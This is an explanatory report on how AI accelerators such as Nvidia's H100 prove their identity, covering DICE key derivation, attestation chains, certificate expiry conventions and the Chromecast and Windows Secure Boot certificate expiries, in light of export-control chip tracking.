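# Certificate lifetimes, cryptographic agility and post-quantum migration for keys fused into AI chips

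## How a chip proves which chip it is

An AI accelerator is a processor built for the heavy arithmetic of training and running AI models. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs). Recent accelerators have a cryptographic identity, consisting of a private key unique to each chip and a certificate in which the maker vouches for the matching public key. The chip signs messages with the private key. Cloud customers use this identity to check that a rented machine contains a genuine GPU running unaltered firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) before they load confidential data onto it. Governments are also interested because they could use the identity to count and locate chips after export.

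The secrets behind the key go into the silicon at the factory and stay there for the life of the chip. But neither the certificate nor the signature algorithm is guaranteed to last that long.

### Signatures, hashes and certificates

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length, such as 384 bits. Changing one letter of the input gives a completely different output, and nobody has a practical way to recover the input from the output. A hash can therefore stand in for a long piece of data, such as a firmware image. In device identity standards, a *measurement* is the hash of a piece of code.

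A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The holder of the private key computes a signature over a message, and anyone with the public key can check it. The check fails if someone has altered the message or signed it with a different key. Publishing the public key is safe only as long as a particular mathematical problem remains hard to solve. For RSA, the oldest widely used scheme, that problem is factoring very large numbers. Elliptic-curve signatures depend on a different problem.

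A public key is just a long number, so the verifier needs some reason to connect it with a chip. A certificate is a small signed file that provides this by pairing the public key with a name, such as a device's serial number. The certificate authority that signed it may have a certificate for its key from a higher authority, and so on, forming a certificate chain up to a root certificate that the verifier must already hold and trust. Richardson (2025), in *A Taxonomy of operational security considerations for manufacturer installed keys*, describes a three-level arrangement of a root, an intermediate authority and the device as common. The maker keeps the root key offline, where using it can take days or weeks, and the intermediate authority signs certificates whenever the factory needs them.

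### Four things that are easy to confuse

The unique device secret is a random value that the factory writes into fuses, which are bits in the chip that can be set once and never reset. The chip computes keys from this secret and never signs with the secret itself. *Hardware Requirements for a Device Identifier Composition Engine* (2024), a specification from the Trusted Computing Group, an industry standards body, requires that the secrets be statistically unique and that only the code that derives keys can read them. The specification is for small embedded devices, but chip makers have also adopted it. The secret's length limits the strength of every key computed from it. Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust (the small block of hardware and fixed code on which the rest of a chip's security relies), uses 512 bits of fuses for the secret, according to the CHIPS Alliance, which publishes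 the design.

The chip's boot ROM computes the identity key from this secret. The boot ROM is the first code that runs at power-on, and the maker fixes it in the silicon. Android's *Device Identifier Composition Engine* describes how this works on phones. The ROM reads the secret, blocks further access to it until the next start, and feeds it into a function that generates a permanent key pair. The same input gives the same keys every time, so the chip need not store the private key. Not every accelerator works this way. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the fuses on Nvidia's H100 hold the identity key itself. Nvidia publishes few specifications, so the researchers pieced this together from patents, talks and the open part of Nvidia's driver, and some details remain guesswork.

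The fuses also hold a hash of the maker's public key for firmware, which doesn't identify the chip. New firmware comes with a public key and a signature. The boot ROM hashes the key, compares the result with the fused hash, and uses the key to check the signature only if they match. Unlike the identity key, which outsiders use to check the chip, the fused hash lets the chip check its maker. The hash isn't secret, and every chip of a model can share it. Caliptra keeps it in a separate 384-bit field. In *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) describe the result on Nvidia's recent GPUs, which run only firmware that Nvidia has signed.

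The device certificate is ordinary data. The CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Subsystem Provisioning Guide* lists the fuses and the identity certificate as separate things for the factory to install. Caliptra's ROM generates a certificate request, which contains the public key but no secret, and a certificate authority turns the request into a certificate. The file can then be stored in flash memory, a driver or a database. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* describes how the ConnectX-9 network chip's certificate chain is split across several places. Three certificates are part of the device's software image, the factory writes a fourth into protected memory, and the chip generates the rest at each start. Since a certificate only describes a public key, the maker can sign a new one for the same key without changing any fuses, but the new file must still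 reach everyone who needs it.

| | Where it sits | Secret? | What it does | After manufacture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unique device secret | Fuses | Yes | Raw material for the chip's keys | Fixed |
| Identity key | Computed at each start, or in fuses | The private half | Shows others which chip this is | Fixed while the secret and boot ROM are |
| Hash of the maker's public key | Fuses | No | Lets the boot ROM reject firmware the maker did not sign | Fixed |
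| Device certificate | Flash memory, driver or database | No | Ties the chip's public key to its maker | The maker can issue another |

### How DICE derives keys in layers

An identity key shows which chip is answering but not what firmware it is running. DICE, the Trusted Computing Group's method, deals with this by making further keys depend on the code that the chip has loaded. The boot ROM hashes the first piece of firmware and mixes the hash with the unique device secret:

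CDI = HMAC(UDS, H(firmware))

UDS is the unique device secret, H is a hash function, and HMAC is a hash that takes a key and a message. The result is a new secret called the *compound device identifier* (CDI). The specification also allows a plain hash of the two values joined, but the Trusted Computing Group notes that HMAC protects the device secret better. Before any firmware runs, the hardware blocks access to the device secret and the ROM erases any traces of it from memory. The firmware receives only the CDI, from which nobody can feasibly recover the device secret.

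The procedure then repeats, with the first firmware stage using its CDI much as the ROM used the device secret. It derives a key pair, hashes the next stage, and computes a new CDI to pass on. Each stage also signs a certificate containing the next stage's public key and measurement. The certificate chain thus continues within the chip, where the identity key can act as an embedded certificate authority for the keys above it. The Trusted Computing Group's *DICE Certificate Profiles* (2020) requires the manufacturer to certify the key at the base, either directly or through such an embedded authority.

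If an attacker replaces the first stage with malware, its hash changes, and so do its CDI and every key further up. The malware cannot compute the old keys because it has no access to the device secret. A legitimate security patch also changes the keys, so a long-lived identity key has to come from beneath the firmware that the maker expects to update. Android's ROM computes this key from the device secret alone. The Trusted Computing Group's rules also let a maker put the first measured code in ROM, so that the derived identity stays the same as long as the ROM does.

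The measurements do not cover the code that performs the DICE calculation, and the 2024 specification lets a maker update that code through a process the maker controls. Anyone who relies on the derived keys has to trust that process.

### One check, step by step

To check an H100, a verifier generates a *nonce*, a random number used only once, and asks the GPU for a signed report. The verifier may be a program inside a customer's virtual machine. Without the nonce, an impostor could record a genuine report and replay it later. According to a user's summary on Nvidia's developer forum, in the thread *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, the request passes from the management software through the driver to a processor on the GPU, which returns the signed measurements.

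The GPU signs this report with an attestation key, which is separate from its identity key. (*Attestation* is the general term for a signed report about a device's identity and firmware.) According to Gu and colleagues, the GPU measures its early firmware and certain security fuses at start-up and derives the attestation key from the measurements. The identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key.

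Next the verifier checks the certificate chain. On the H100 it has five certificates: one for the attestation key, one for the device's identity key, one for the Nvidia authority that provisions devices, one for the GPU model, and Nvidia's root. The GPU supplies the first two and the driver supplies the other three. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root with its own, because a compromised driver could otherwise supply a complete chain ending in an attacker's root. It checks each signature in the chain and queries an online Nvidia service to find out whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.

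If the certificate chain is valid, the verifier uses the attestation certificate to check the signature on the report. The verifier also compares the report's 64 measurement records with reference values that Nvidia publishes in signed files, and a mismatch means that the GPU is not in an expected state. Gu and colleagues put the chain check before the request for the report and the forum user puts it after, but the order doesn't affect the outcome. An Open Compute Project design for checking server components has the same main steps: collect measurements, follow the certificates to a trusted root, verify the signature, then accept the device or decide on a remedy.

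A successful check shows that something with access to the right private key just answered, but not that the key is still inside the chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that other chips could pose as the original if someone extracted its key, and says it is unclear how well the H100's key is secured. Nvidia's threat model does not cover attackers who open the chip package and probe the connections inside. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose recognising each GPU by physical quirks of its hardware instead of a stored key. They re-identified GPUs with up to 100% accuracy in small-scale tests, but those tests are little evidence that the method could tell apart a million chips of the same model.

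### How long the identity has to last

A customer who rents a GPU for a week needs to verify its identity only for that week, but export enforcement needs to do so for as long as the chip is worth smuggling. In *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, Avellar and Grunewald (2026) suggest that the US export-control agency keep a central registry of chips and their owners. They also discuss location checks in which servers at known places time a chip's replies, since a fast reply shows that the chip is nearby. In the scheme described in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025), the server first confirms that the reply is signed with a key unique to that chip, because otherwise any nearby computer could answer in its place. Serial numbers on labels are a weak substitute. A 2026 US indictment alleges that three men affiliated with the server maker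 Super Micro had serial-number stickers put on dummy servers to stand in for machines already shipped to China. The Chip Security Act, which would require some means of checking where exported AI chips are, passed a House committee in March 2026 and by November was under consideration for the Senate's annual defence bill (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET at Georgetown University, finds serious shortcomings in timed location checks but still rates them, backed by inspections, as the most feasible option. It recommends that a single body track where each chip should be, even after several changes of owner. If verifiers stop accepting a chip's identity in its sixth year, the chip will still be listed in the registry, but there will be no way to match that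 entry to the hardware remotely.

Whether the identity lasts depends on three periods of time. One is the chip's working life, which runs from installation until the last owner switches it off, perhaps five to ten years later. Wear, electricity costs and the resale market determine its length, and the maker has little control over it once the chip is sold.

A certificate expires at the time given in its notAfter field. A device without a secure clock may set this field to the last second of the year 9999 in the certificates it creates, which by convention means they have no defined expiry. Even such a certificate can become unusable before that date. Richardson considers a maker that loses access to its certificate authority's private key. Existing certificates remain valid until their notAfter dates, but where verifiers require fresh statements that a certificate has not been revoked, every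 identity lapses once the last statement expires. The H100 check requests such statements, so it depends on Nvidia continuing to issue them as well as on the certificate's expiry date.

The algorithm's useful lifetime is the hardest to predict. It ends when someone learns to forge signatures, or when a regulator or standards body forbids the algorithm. A forger who can compute private keys from public ones does not need to open the chip, because anyone can copy the public key from the certificate. A notAfter date in the year 9999 offers no protection against this. The damage could also extend well beyond the chip's identity key, because the signatures in the certificate chain and on the maker's firmware depend on sound algorithms too.

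A maker can renew a certificate by signing a new one. Replacing the algorithm is harder, because a new algorithm needs a new key and hardware or firmware that can use it. Richardson warns that replacing a public key fused into devices to verify firmware can mean physically recalling every device, and concludes that such a key must stay usable for every device's entire lifetime.

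## How long accelerators and their certificates last

The usual estimate that an accelerator works for five to ten years mixes three time spans. The first is the accounting life, the number of years over which a company chooses to spread the chip's cost. The second is how long the first owner runs the chip, which may be longer or shorter than the accounting life. The third is how long a second owner runs it, if there is one. This may be several more years, and the second owner may have no dealings with the maker. A device certificate has to last through both owners' use, but most published figures are accounting lives.

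### Accounting lives and working lives

A company that buys servers spreads their price over their expected useful life and records a share as an expense, called depreciation, each year. Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet and Meta use roughly five or six years for GPUs and other hardware, according to Fortune (2026). Meta has used 5.5 years for most servers and network equipment since January 2025, according to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*.

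These estimates have risen quickly. In 2022 Microsoft and Alphabet each moved from four years to six. Meta went from four to 5.5 in three steps, and CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, went from five to six in 2023. Amazon reached six years in 2024 but later shortened its estimate for some equipment, citing AI and machine learning.

A longer assumed life lowers yearly depreciation and so raises reported profit. Hudson Labs puts the effect of Meta's latest extension, of only half a year, at $2.92 billion less depreciation and $2.59 billion more net income in 2025. Because the companies gain from a high estimate, an extension is weak evidence of durability, though they may well have learned that their servers last longer than they first assumed. The estimates also group accelerators with other equipment. CTech reports that Meta has assigned some non-AI servers a seven-year life, which suggests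 that it expects its AI servers to have shorter lives.

Some critics think even five years is too long. Fortune quotes one of them, Brightman, who contrasts AI hardware with the steel mills and rail tracks that earlier industries depreciated over 40 to 45 years. Brightman argues that GPUs' real lives are much shorter than the accounts show, and the article's headline gives a figure of three years. A chip is obsolete in this economic sense once its revenue no longer covers its yearly depreciation, running costs and the cost of the capital tied up in it.

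An owner deciding whether to switch a chip off would use a different test, because the purchase price is already spent. Suppose a GPU earns $1.00 an hour, costs $0.40 an hour to power, house and maintain, and carries another $0.80 an hour in depreciation and capital costs. It loses $0.20 an hour, so it is obsolete by the economic test. But switching it off would raise the loss to $0.80 an hour, so the owner will keep it running or sell it to someone who will. The exception is a data centre that is short of electricity, where a newer chip may earn more from the same power and replace the old one. The old chip then reaches the resale market earlier and at a lower price. Even if Brightman is right about investors' returns, verifiers would still need to recognise these chips for many years.

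Operators have kept some accelerators in first use for longer than their accounting life. Microsoft set September 2025 as the retirement date for the Azure cloud machines that contain Nvidia's V100, a GPU launched in 2017. Azure had rented them out since 2018, so their first use lasted about seven years. Amin Vahdat, who runs Google's AI infrastructure, said in late 2025 that Google's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs (accelerators of its own design) were still fully in use. These older chips draw far less power than current ones, though, and may have aged more slowly. The oldest H100s date from 2022 and are only about four years old, so nobody has yet observed a full working life for a GPU of that generation.

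A cloud provider's retirement date marks only the end of a GPU's first use, and there is much less evidence about what happens afterwards. If a second owner runs a seven-year-old GPU for another three years, it will have been in use for ten. This example makes the upper end of the usual range plausible, but it isn't a measurement. Five years is too short for a maker to plan on, since it only matches the lifetime that first owners already assume in their accounts. Ten years from the date of manufacture is a more sensible target for the chip's identity.

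### What the notAfter date means

A certificate in the standard X.509 format has a notBefore date and a notAfter date. The verifier checks these dates against its own clock, and the chip does not check them. *PKIX Certificate and CRL Profile* (Cooper, 2008), the internet standard better known as RFC 5280, defines the interval between the dates narrowly, as the time for which the certificate authority promises to maintain information about the certificate's status, chiefly whether the authority has revoked it.

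The year-9999 convention comes from RFC 5280, which gives the example of a certificate that ties a model and serial number to a public key. The notAfter field of such a certificate "SHOULD be assigned" the value 99991231235959Z, where SHOULD means that exceptions are allowed for a good reason. Certificates use an older format with two-digit years for dates through 2049, but software reads a 50 in that format as 1950, so the year-9999 value needs a format with four-digit years.

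If an authority cannot maintain status information for a certificate until its notAfter date, even if that date is in the year 9999, it MUST ensure that no valid chain to the certificate remains once it stops. It can let its own certificates expire or revoke them, and verifiers must also stop trusting its key as a root. Under this rule, a GPU maker that ended support for a model after eight years would have to invalidate the identities of chips that were still running. Some engineers instead hold that a factory identity certificate never expires and is never revoked. That spares the maker from maintaining status information, but it leaves no standard way to withdraw the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked.

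IEEE 802.1AR, the standard that defines the identity key and its certificate, also recommends an expiry date in the year 9999. A 2017 post in the openssl-users thread *Doubt regarding O-SSL and setting the duration of certificates* quotes the clause. According to the clause, devices with such a certificate are expected to operate indefinitely and "should use" this value, and software that checks them is expected to keep accepting it. The IEEE revised the standard in 2018, and later descriptions match the earlier text. *Background for 802.1AR Adoption* (Pfaff, 2021), a set of Siemens slides, describes the validity field as "should be eternal". Because this is only a recommendation, a maker that prefers a fixed date can still follow the standard.

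The DICE certificate profiles are looser still. In the July 2026 review draft of version 1.2, the Trusted Computing Group writes that devices without a secure clock "can" use the non-expiring year-9999 value. "Can" is not one of the draft's formal requirement words, so the sentence only describes a possibility. None of the draft's four certificate profiles contains a rule about validity. Encryption Consulting, a security consultancy, does list the year-9999 value among the requirements of version 1.1, published in April 2025.

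The DICE passage concerns certificates that a device creates for itself, such as the one for its attestation key. A chip without access to the current date cannot work out a sensible expiry date. These certificates may not last long anyway, because the device either creates new ones at every start or keeps them only until its firmware changes. This reason does not apply to the device certificate that the maker signs at the factory, because the maker's certificate authority has a clock. For that certificate, the reason is the one given in 802.1AR, that nobody knows when the device will go out of use.

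Besides its accelerators, a server usually contains a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a separate security chip with its own identity. A TPM's device certificate is called an endorsement certificate. The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG EK Credential Profile* (2024), a review draft of version 2.6, lets the manufacturer choose the validity period. It gives five to ten years as typical for PCs. For devices that belong to an organisation rather than a particular person, such as servers and routers, it says that an expiry date in the year 9999 "should be used". The Trusted Computing Group published version 2.7 in March 2026.

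Under the same passage of the 2024 draft, manufacturers SHOULD also consider how long the endorsement key will remain strong enough when they choose the period. For a server's TPM with an RSA or elliptic-curve key, the two recommendations conflict. The server's expected use favours the year 9999, while the key's strength favours a date before governments stop accepting these algorithms. The draft does not specify which recommendation takes precedence.

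Accelerators and other server components often present their certificates through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), which lets one component request another's identity and measurements. A device has up to eight slots for certificate chains, and slot 0 holds the chain for the device's own identity. According to Encryption Consulting, the validity of this chain is "typically" set to the year-9999 value. Verifiers check SPDM chains under RFC 5280, so the duty to maintain status information applies here too.

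### The periods that makers use

Because the standards mostly make recommendations, a buyer has to look at the certificates themselves. In the documentation of strongSwan, an open-source program for encrypted network connections, *Trusted Platform Module 2.0* shows two certificates from a real Intel TPM and three from an STMicroelectronics one. TPMs are security chips, not accelerators, but these certificates show how differently two large makers have set the validity period.

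| Maker and product | Certificate for one chip | Intermediate certificate | Root certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intel, TPM built into the processor platform | September 2019 to the end of 2049 (about 30 years) | Not established | Not established |
| STMicroelectronics, separate TPM chip | February or March 2020 to 1 January 2031 (just under 11 years) | Not established | Not established |
| Nvidia, accelerators | Not established | Not established | Not established |
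| AMD, accelerators | Not established | Not established | Not established |

Neither maker used the year 9999. strongSwan prints the expiry of Intel's certificates as 00:59:59 on 1 January 2050, which is the last second of 2049 in UTC. That is also the latest time that the date format with two-digit years can express, so Intel may have chosen the latest date that older software could read. The certificates expire well after the dates by which governments plan to retire the elliptic-curve and RSA keys they contain.

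STMicroelectronics, by contrast, seems to set one end date for a whole batch or product line rather than a fixed number of years from manufacture. Its three certificates, all from one chip, start on 8 February, 11 February and 9 March 2020 but end at the same moment. With a shared end date, chips made later in a product's run get shorter certificates. A chip built in 2026 with the same end date would have a certificate that lasts less than five years.

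The dates in a certificate are not secret, so anyone who has an accelerator can fill in its row of the table. On an H100, a buyer can read the notAfter field of all five certificates in the chain. A large customer could reasonably ask for all of these dates before signing a purchase contract, since the date on the chip's own certificate would not be enough.

### A chain ends at its earliest expiry date

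To check a chain, the verifier applies the same tests to each certificate in it. Under the procedure in Cooper's standard, the signature must be correct, the current time must fall within the validity period, the authority must not have revoked the certificate, and the issuer's name must match the certificate above. If any certificate fails a test, the whole chain fails. A chain of n certificates therefore stops working at

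E = min(notAfter₁, notAfter₂, …, notAfterₙ),

or earlier, if an authority revokes one of them or stops publishing the status information that the verifier asks for.

An authority whose own certificate ends in 2031 can sign a device certificate that runs to 9999. *Certificates need not be limited to the CA's validity period* (Tweedale, 2019) shows that nothing in RFC 5280 forbids this. The RFC defines the validity period as the time during which the issuer promises to maintain information about the certificate's status, and the definition does not mention the issuer's own notAfter date. However, the later date on the device certificate does not keep the chain valid after the issuer's certificate expires.

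Suppose a maker creates a root certificate in January 2022 that is valid for 25 years. In March 2024 it creates an intermediate certificate for a new GPU model, valid for seven years. In June 2026 the factory builds one of these GPUs and installs a device certificate with an expiry date in the year 9999. A cloud company runs the GPU for six years and sells it, and in September 2032 the buyer checks whether it is genuine.

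| Certificate | Valid from | notAfter | In date in September 2032? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | January 2022 | January 2047 | Yes |
| Intermediate, for this GPU model | March 2024 | March 2031 | No |
| This GPU | June 2026 | End of 9999 | Yes |

The check fails even though the GPU is genuine, its key is intact and its own certificate has not expired. The chain stopped working in March 2031, four years and nine months after the factory built the GPU, which is less than the accounting life of most servers. The first owner would have run into the problem more than a year before the sale, unless it had stopped checking by then. A registry trying to confirm the change of owner remotely would get the same failure.

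If the factory were still making the model in June 2028, those GPUs would have only two years and nine months before the intermediate certificate expired. An intermediate certificate has to cover the whole production run and then the full life of the last chip made. If production ended in December 2028 and chips worked for ten years, the intermediate would have to last until December 2038. That is almost 15 years from its creation, about twice the lifetime the maker chose.

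An expired root certificate does not necessarily break the chain. In the RFC 5280 procedure, the verifier starts from a trusted name and public key and checks dates only on the certificates below them. Some software checks the root's date anyway, so makers cannot count on verifiers to ignore it.

Industrial equipment makers face the same problem because their machines often outlast the makers' own certificates. The OPC Foundation's *Device Identity*, part of a standard for industrial automation, warns that a certificate authority's certificate can expire even when the device's does not, after which nobody can fully verify the device. The OPC Foundation advises manufacturers to plan for certificates that stay verifiable over a device's expected lifetime, and owners to prepare for devices they cannot verify. The standard also includes signed "tickets" that describe a device. An authority whose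 certificate has not expired can extend a ticket's validity by adding its signature.

Matter, a standard for smart-home devices, avoids the problem because it does not require a device's certificate to be valid on the day it is checked. Pigweed's *Updated DAC Validation Procedure to Match the Spec* describes a code change that removed the test for this, to match the standard. One version of the software now checks whether the certificates of the authorities above the device were valid on the device certificate's notBefore date. Another version ignores the dates. Under the first version, the GPU in the example would be checked as of June 2026, so it would pass in 2032 and in any later year.

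Under that approach, a thief who steals an authority's private key after its certificate has expired can still make acceptable certificates, which normal expiry checks would prevent. The thief writes an old notBefore date into a new certificate, and the chain passes. Verifiers would need some other evidence of when the maker signed the certificate, such as a dated public list of every device certificate. A maker that adopted a check like Matter's for accelerators would also have to destroy its retired signing keys, or protect them for as long as anyone might check a chip.

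### Why web certificates are getting shorter

Website certificates, by contrast, are becoming shorter-lived. In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where browser makers and certificate authorities agree on rules for the web, voted to cut their maximum life in stages from 398 days. The limit fell to 200 days on 15 March 2026, and it will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. A 47-day certificate issued at the factory would expire before most new GPUs had reached a working data centre and finished their first tests.

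One reason for the cut is that the facts in a web certificate can go out of date. The certificate ties a public key to a domain name, and domain names change hands. A previous owner who still holds a valid certificate could impersonate the new owner. A device certificate ties a key to a model and serial number, which never change. It doesn't name the chip's owner, so it remains accurate when the chip is sold.

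On the web, short certificate lifetimes also limit the damage from stolen keys. Browsers do not reliably check whether an authority has revoked a certificate, so a thief may be able to use a stolen key until the certificate expires. A 47-day limit shortens that period, and very short-lived certificates make revocation almost unnecessary. But this works only because a web server can create a new key pair whenever it renews. An accelerator's identity key normally stays the same when its certificate is renewed, so someone who had extracted the private key could keep using it. Short lifetimes would help only if the maker knew about the theft and refused to renew the certificate, which is much the same as revoking it.

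Web servers are also easier to renew often, because they are online almost all the time and software can request and install new certificates automatically. Accelerators may spend months in a warehouse, in transit or in a data centre cut off from the internet, and a chip that missed its renewal would look like a counterfeit when it came back online. Renewal every 47 days would mean about 78 certificates for each chip over ten years, or 78 million for a fleet of a million chips. Computers can easily sign that many, but delivering them is harder because the maker no longer controls the machines and some owners have reasons to avoid contact with it.

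If verifiers accepted only fresh certificates, frequent renewal would also let the maker end a chip's identity by not renewing its certificate, and a government could order the maker to do so. Export enforcers might welcome that for smuggled chips. But an honest second-hand buyer would depend on the maker's goodwill every few weeks, and a failure at the maker's certificate authority would affect every customer within 47 days. With long-lived certificates, the maker has to act to withdraw an identity, so neglect does less harm, at least until the status information expires.

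One argument for short web certificates does apply to AI chips. Organisations that renew certificates often keep their tools working and their staff practised, and they notice quickly when the process breaks. A chip maker that signs an intermediate certificate once every 15 years may find that the people who knew the procedure have left. To stay in practice, it could renew its intermediate certificates every few years, well before they expire, and leave the certificates of individual chips unchanged. It would then replace a handful of files instead of millions.

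Owners can also use shorter-lived certificates alongside the maker's long-lived one. The OPC Foundation's rules allow a long-lived device certificate only for onboarding, when a new owner first checks a device and accepts it into its network. For daily work, the owner can issue its own certificates with any lifetime it chooses and renew them automatically. A cloud company could treat its accelerators this way and rely on the maker's chain only on the day of delivery. But a later buyer has no reason to trust certificates that the seller issued, so it must go back to the maker's chain, which may be six years old or more by then.

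## What happens when a certificate expires before the chip is retired

When a certificate expires, nothing changes inside the chip. The identity key still works, and the chip still signs reports. Whether anything fails depends on the verifier.

### How verifiers treat an expired certificate

Most verifiers reject the whole certificate chain if any certificate in it has expired. RFC 5280 requires this, and standard software libraries do it by default. Rejection is the safe choice when a verifier knows nothing else about the chip, but a genuine GPU with an expired intermediate certificate is rejected just as a counterfeit would be.

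A verifier can also ignore the certificate's dates, as one version of the Matter software does. Genuine chips then keep passing, but so does anyone with a stolen key until the maker revokes the certificate and the verifier learns of the revocation.

One compromise is to accept signatures that can be shown to have existed before the certificate expired. The signer's own date is not enough, because someone who steals the signing key can write any date. The signer therefore sends a hash of the signature to a timestamping service, which adds the current time and signs the two together. If a maker obtains a timestamp for a firmware signature in 2028 and its certificate expires in 2030, a verifier in 2034 can still establish that the signature existed while the certificate was valid.

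Timestamping suits firmware, which the maker signs once. It doesn't help with a live attestation check after the certificate has expired, because the chip signs a nonce that the verifier has just generated, so the signature is always made after the expiry date. Timestamps are more useful for records. A regulator that receives an attestation report in 2029 and has to defend it in court in 2034 could use a timestamp to show that the report existed while the certificate chain was valid. A timestamp on each device certificate would also stop someone who steals a retired authority's key from backdating new certificates. The timestamping service's own certificate expires too, so long-term archives need a fresh timestamp before then.

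The boot ROM needs a trusted clock to check a certificate's dates when it verifies the maker's signature on firmware, but a chip that is starting up doesn't have one. An accelerator typically has no battery to keep a clock running while the power is off, so it would have to get the date from the host server. The server's owner could set the date back to load old firmware with known flaws. An honest owner whose server has a dead clock battery could find that a valid certificate appears not to have started yet.

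A chip can infer that the current date is no earlier than the build date of the newest firmware it has accepted. That lower bound can prove that a certificate has expired but not that it is still valid, so chip designers have good reason to leave dates out of boot checks. A verifier inside a rented virtual machine has a milder version of the problem. It normally gets the time from the cloud operator's host, and the operator is one of the parties that confidential computing aims to guard against. The verifier should get the date from an authenticated outside source.

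### The Chromecast outage of March 2025

The Chromecast is a Google device that plugs into a television and plays video chosen on a phone. On 9 March 2025, two models, the second-generation Chromecast and the Chromecast Audio, stopped accepting connections from Google's apps. Owners saw an error message that called the Chromecast an "untrusted device" and suggested outdated firmware as a possible cause (Cluley, 2025, *Chromecast chaos*).

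The failed check closely resembles accelerator attestation. Before a phone or computer sends anything to a Chromecast, it checks the device's certificate to confirm that Google made it, according to mensfeld.pl. The chain ran through an intermediate authority whose ten-year certificate had just expired. Google never confirmed that the expiry was the cause, according to Gadget Hacks' *Chromecast Fix Saved Old Devices, But Most Have Lost Security Support* (2026), but the evidence is strong. Some owners got their devices working again by setting the phone's clock to a date before 9 March. That also suggests that the phone did the check, although CyberInsider's *Google rolls out fix for bricked Chromecast devices but there's a catch* describes it as a check by Google's servers. Unofficial apps such as VLC kept working throughout, according to Slashdot's *As Chromecast Outage Drags On, Fix Could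 Be Days To Weeks Away*.

Google (2025) acknowledged the problem on 10 March, said the next day that it had found the cause, and began sending out new firmware on 13 March. It declared the disruption fixed on 17 March. By then many owners had tried a factory reset. A reset Chromecast has to be set up again through the Google Home app, and that setup failed, so the device could not get online to download the new firmware. These owners had to wait for a new version of the app, which reached all users on 20 March, 11 days after the outage began.

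Tom Hebb, a software engineer who had studied the Chromecast, estimated that a fix could take more than a month to prepare, but Google took four days. According to CyberInsider, a Reddit user who examined the update found that the only significant change was a new certificate for the intermediate authority, with the same key and an expiry date in 2045. Bitdefender instead describes the update as a move to a new certificate authority. The same-key account fits the speed of the repair better, because the signatures on existing device certificates would remain correct, while a new authority key would have required a new certificate for every Chromecast.

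An accelerator maker could use the same repair. On an H100 the driver supplies the intermediate certificates, so a new driver could deliver replacements without any change to the GPU. Verifiers could also download the replacements, since certificates are public. But Google controlled both the devices and the apps that checked them. An accelerator maker doesn't control the software of cloud companies, customers and export registries, some of which may run on isolated networks, so one verifier might accept a repaired chain months before another.

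The reset Chromecasts also show the danger of making updates depend on the identity check. If a data centre's management software will not connect to a GPU that fails attestation, it may also be unable to install the driver that would make the GPU pass. Windows has a related deadline in 2027. Certificates that PCs use to recognise Microsoft's update servers expire on 17 May and 19 June, and administrators will need to act to keep some versions of Windows connected, according to Microsoft's *Prepare for Windows Update certificate rotation in 2027* (2026).

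Google repaired the second-generation Chromecast about five years after its promised update period ended, but buyers of used accelerators should not count on getting such a late repair.

### Microsoft's Secure Boot certificates in 2026

With Secure Boot, a PC's firmware starts only software that has a trusted signature. Unlike in attestation, the machine does the checking, and what it checks is its supplier's software. The firmware stores a list of trusted certificates and a list of revoked software. A *key enrollment key* authorises changes to both lists. A platform key, which typically belongs to the hardware manufacturer, authorises changes to the key enrollment key.

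Windows PCs have carried the same set of Microsoft certificates since Windows 8 introduced Secure Boot. Microsoft issued these certificates in 2011, and all of them expired in 2026. Microsoft (2025) lists the dates and the replacements:

| 2011 certificate | Expired in 2026 | 2023 replacement | What the authority signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Corporation KEK CA | 24 June | Microsoft Corporation KEK 2K CA | Changes to the two lists |
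| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Microsoft UEFI CA | Other companies' boot software |
| Microsoft UEFI CA | 27 June | Microsoft Option ROM UEFI CA | Start-up drivers on add-in cards |
| Microsoft Windows Production PCA | 19 October | Windows UEFI CA | The Windows boot loader |

The expiry of Windows Secure Boot certificates affected far more machines than the Chromecast outage. According to a Microsoft message reposted by itelio (2025), it affects most supported Windows systems released since 2012 and their virtual machines, but not the Copilot+ PCs released in 2025. Yet PCs without the new certificates were still starting five days after the last expiry, as Maldonado (2026) reported in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente*. Their firmware must therefore accept signatures from authorities whose certificates have expired.

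A PC without the 2023 certificates gradually loses protection. According to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026), it still installs ordinary updates but can no longer install new versions of the boot manager, new revocations or fixes for flaws in the start-up process. Microsoft signs new boot software under the 2023 authorities, which a PC with only the 2011 certificates does not trust. Pixel Magazine's *Certificados do Secure Boot expiram hoje, vê já o teu Windows* (2026) warns that owners may not notice that their PCs have become less secure. The problem can go undiscovered for years, whereas the Chromecast failure was obvious within hours.

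Microsoft had the replacement certificates ready three years before the first expiry and published its notice a year before. Even so, Clubic's *Votre PC Windows 11 pourrait enfin recevoir les nouveaux certificats Secure Boot* (2026) reported on 24 June, the day of the first expiry, that the company was still extending the rollout to more PCs. Arden White, a Microsoft engineer, called the dates "hard deadlines" but said the procedure for installing new certificates would stay the same afterwards, so a PC that missed the date might still be repaired later. Microsoft also says that a PC's age does not determine whether it can take the new certificates. Some old machines can, while others have faulty firmware that their manufacturer never corrected. Virtual machines also had failures of their own, and Microsoft's *Secure Boot Certificate updates* lists one on its Hyper-V system.

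This affects accelerators directly because many add-in cards carry a start-up driver, called an option ROM, whose signature Secure Boot checks. If a new card's option ROM is signed only under the 2023 authority, a server with only the 2011 certificates will not accept its signature. The server may then be unable to use the card, even if every certificate on the card is valid.

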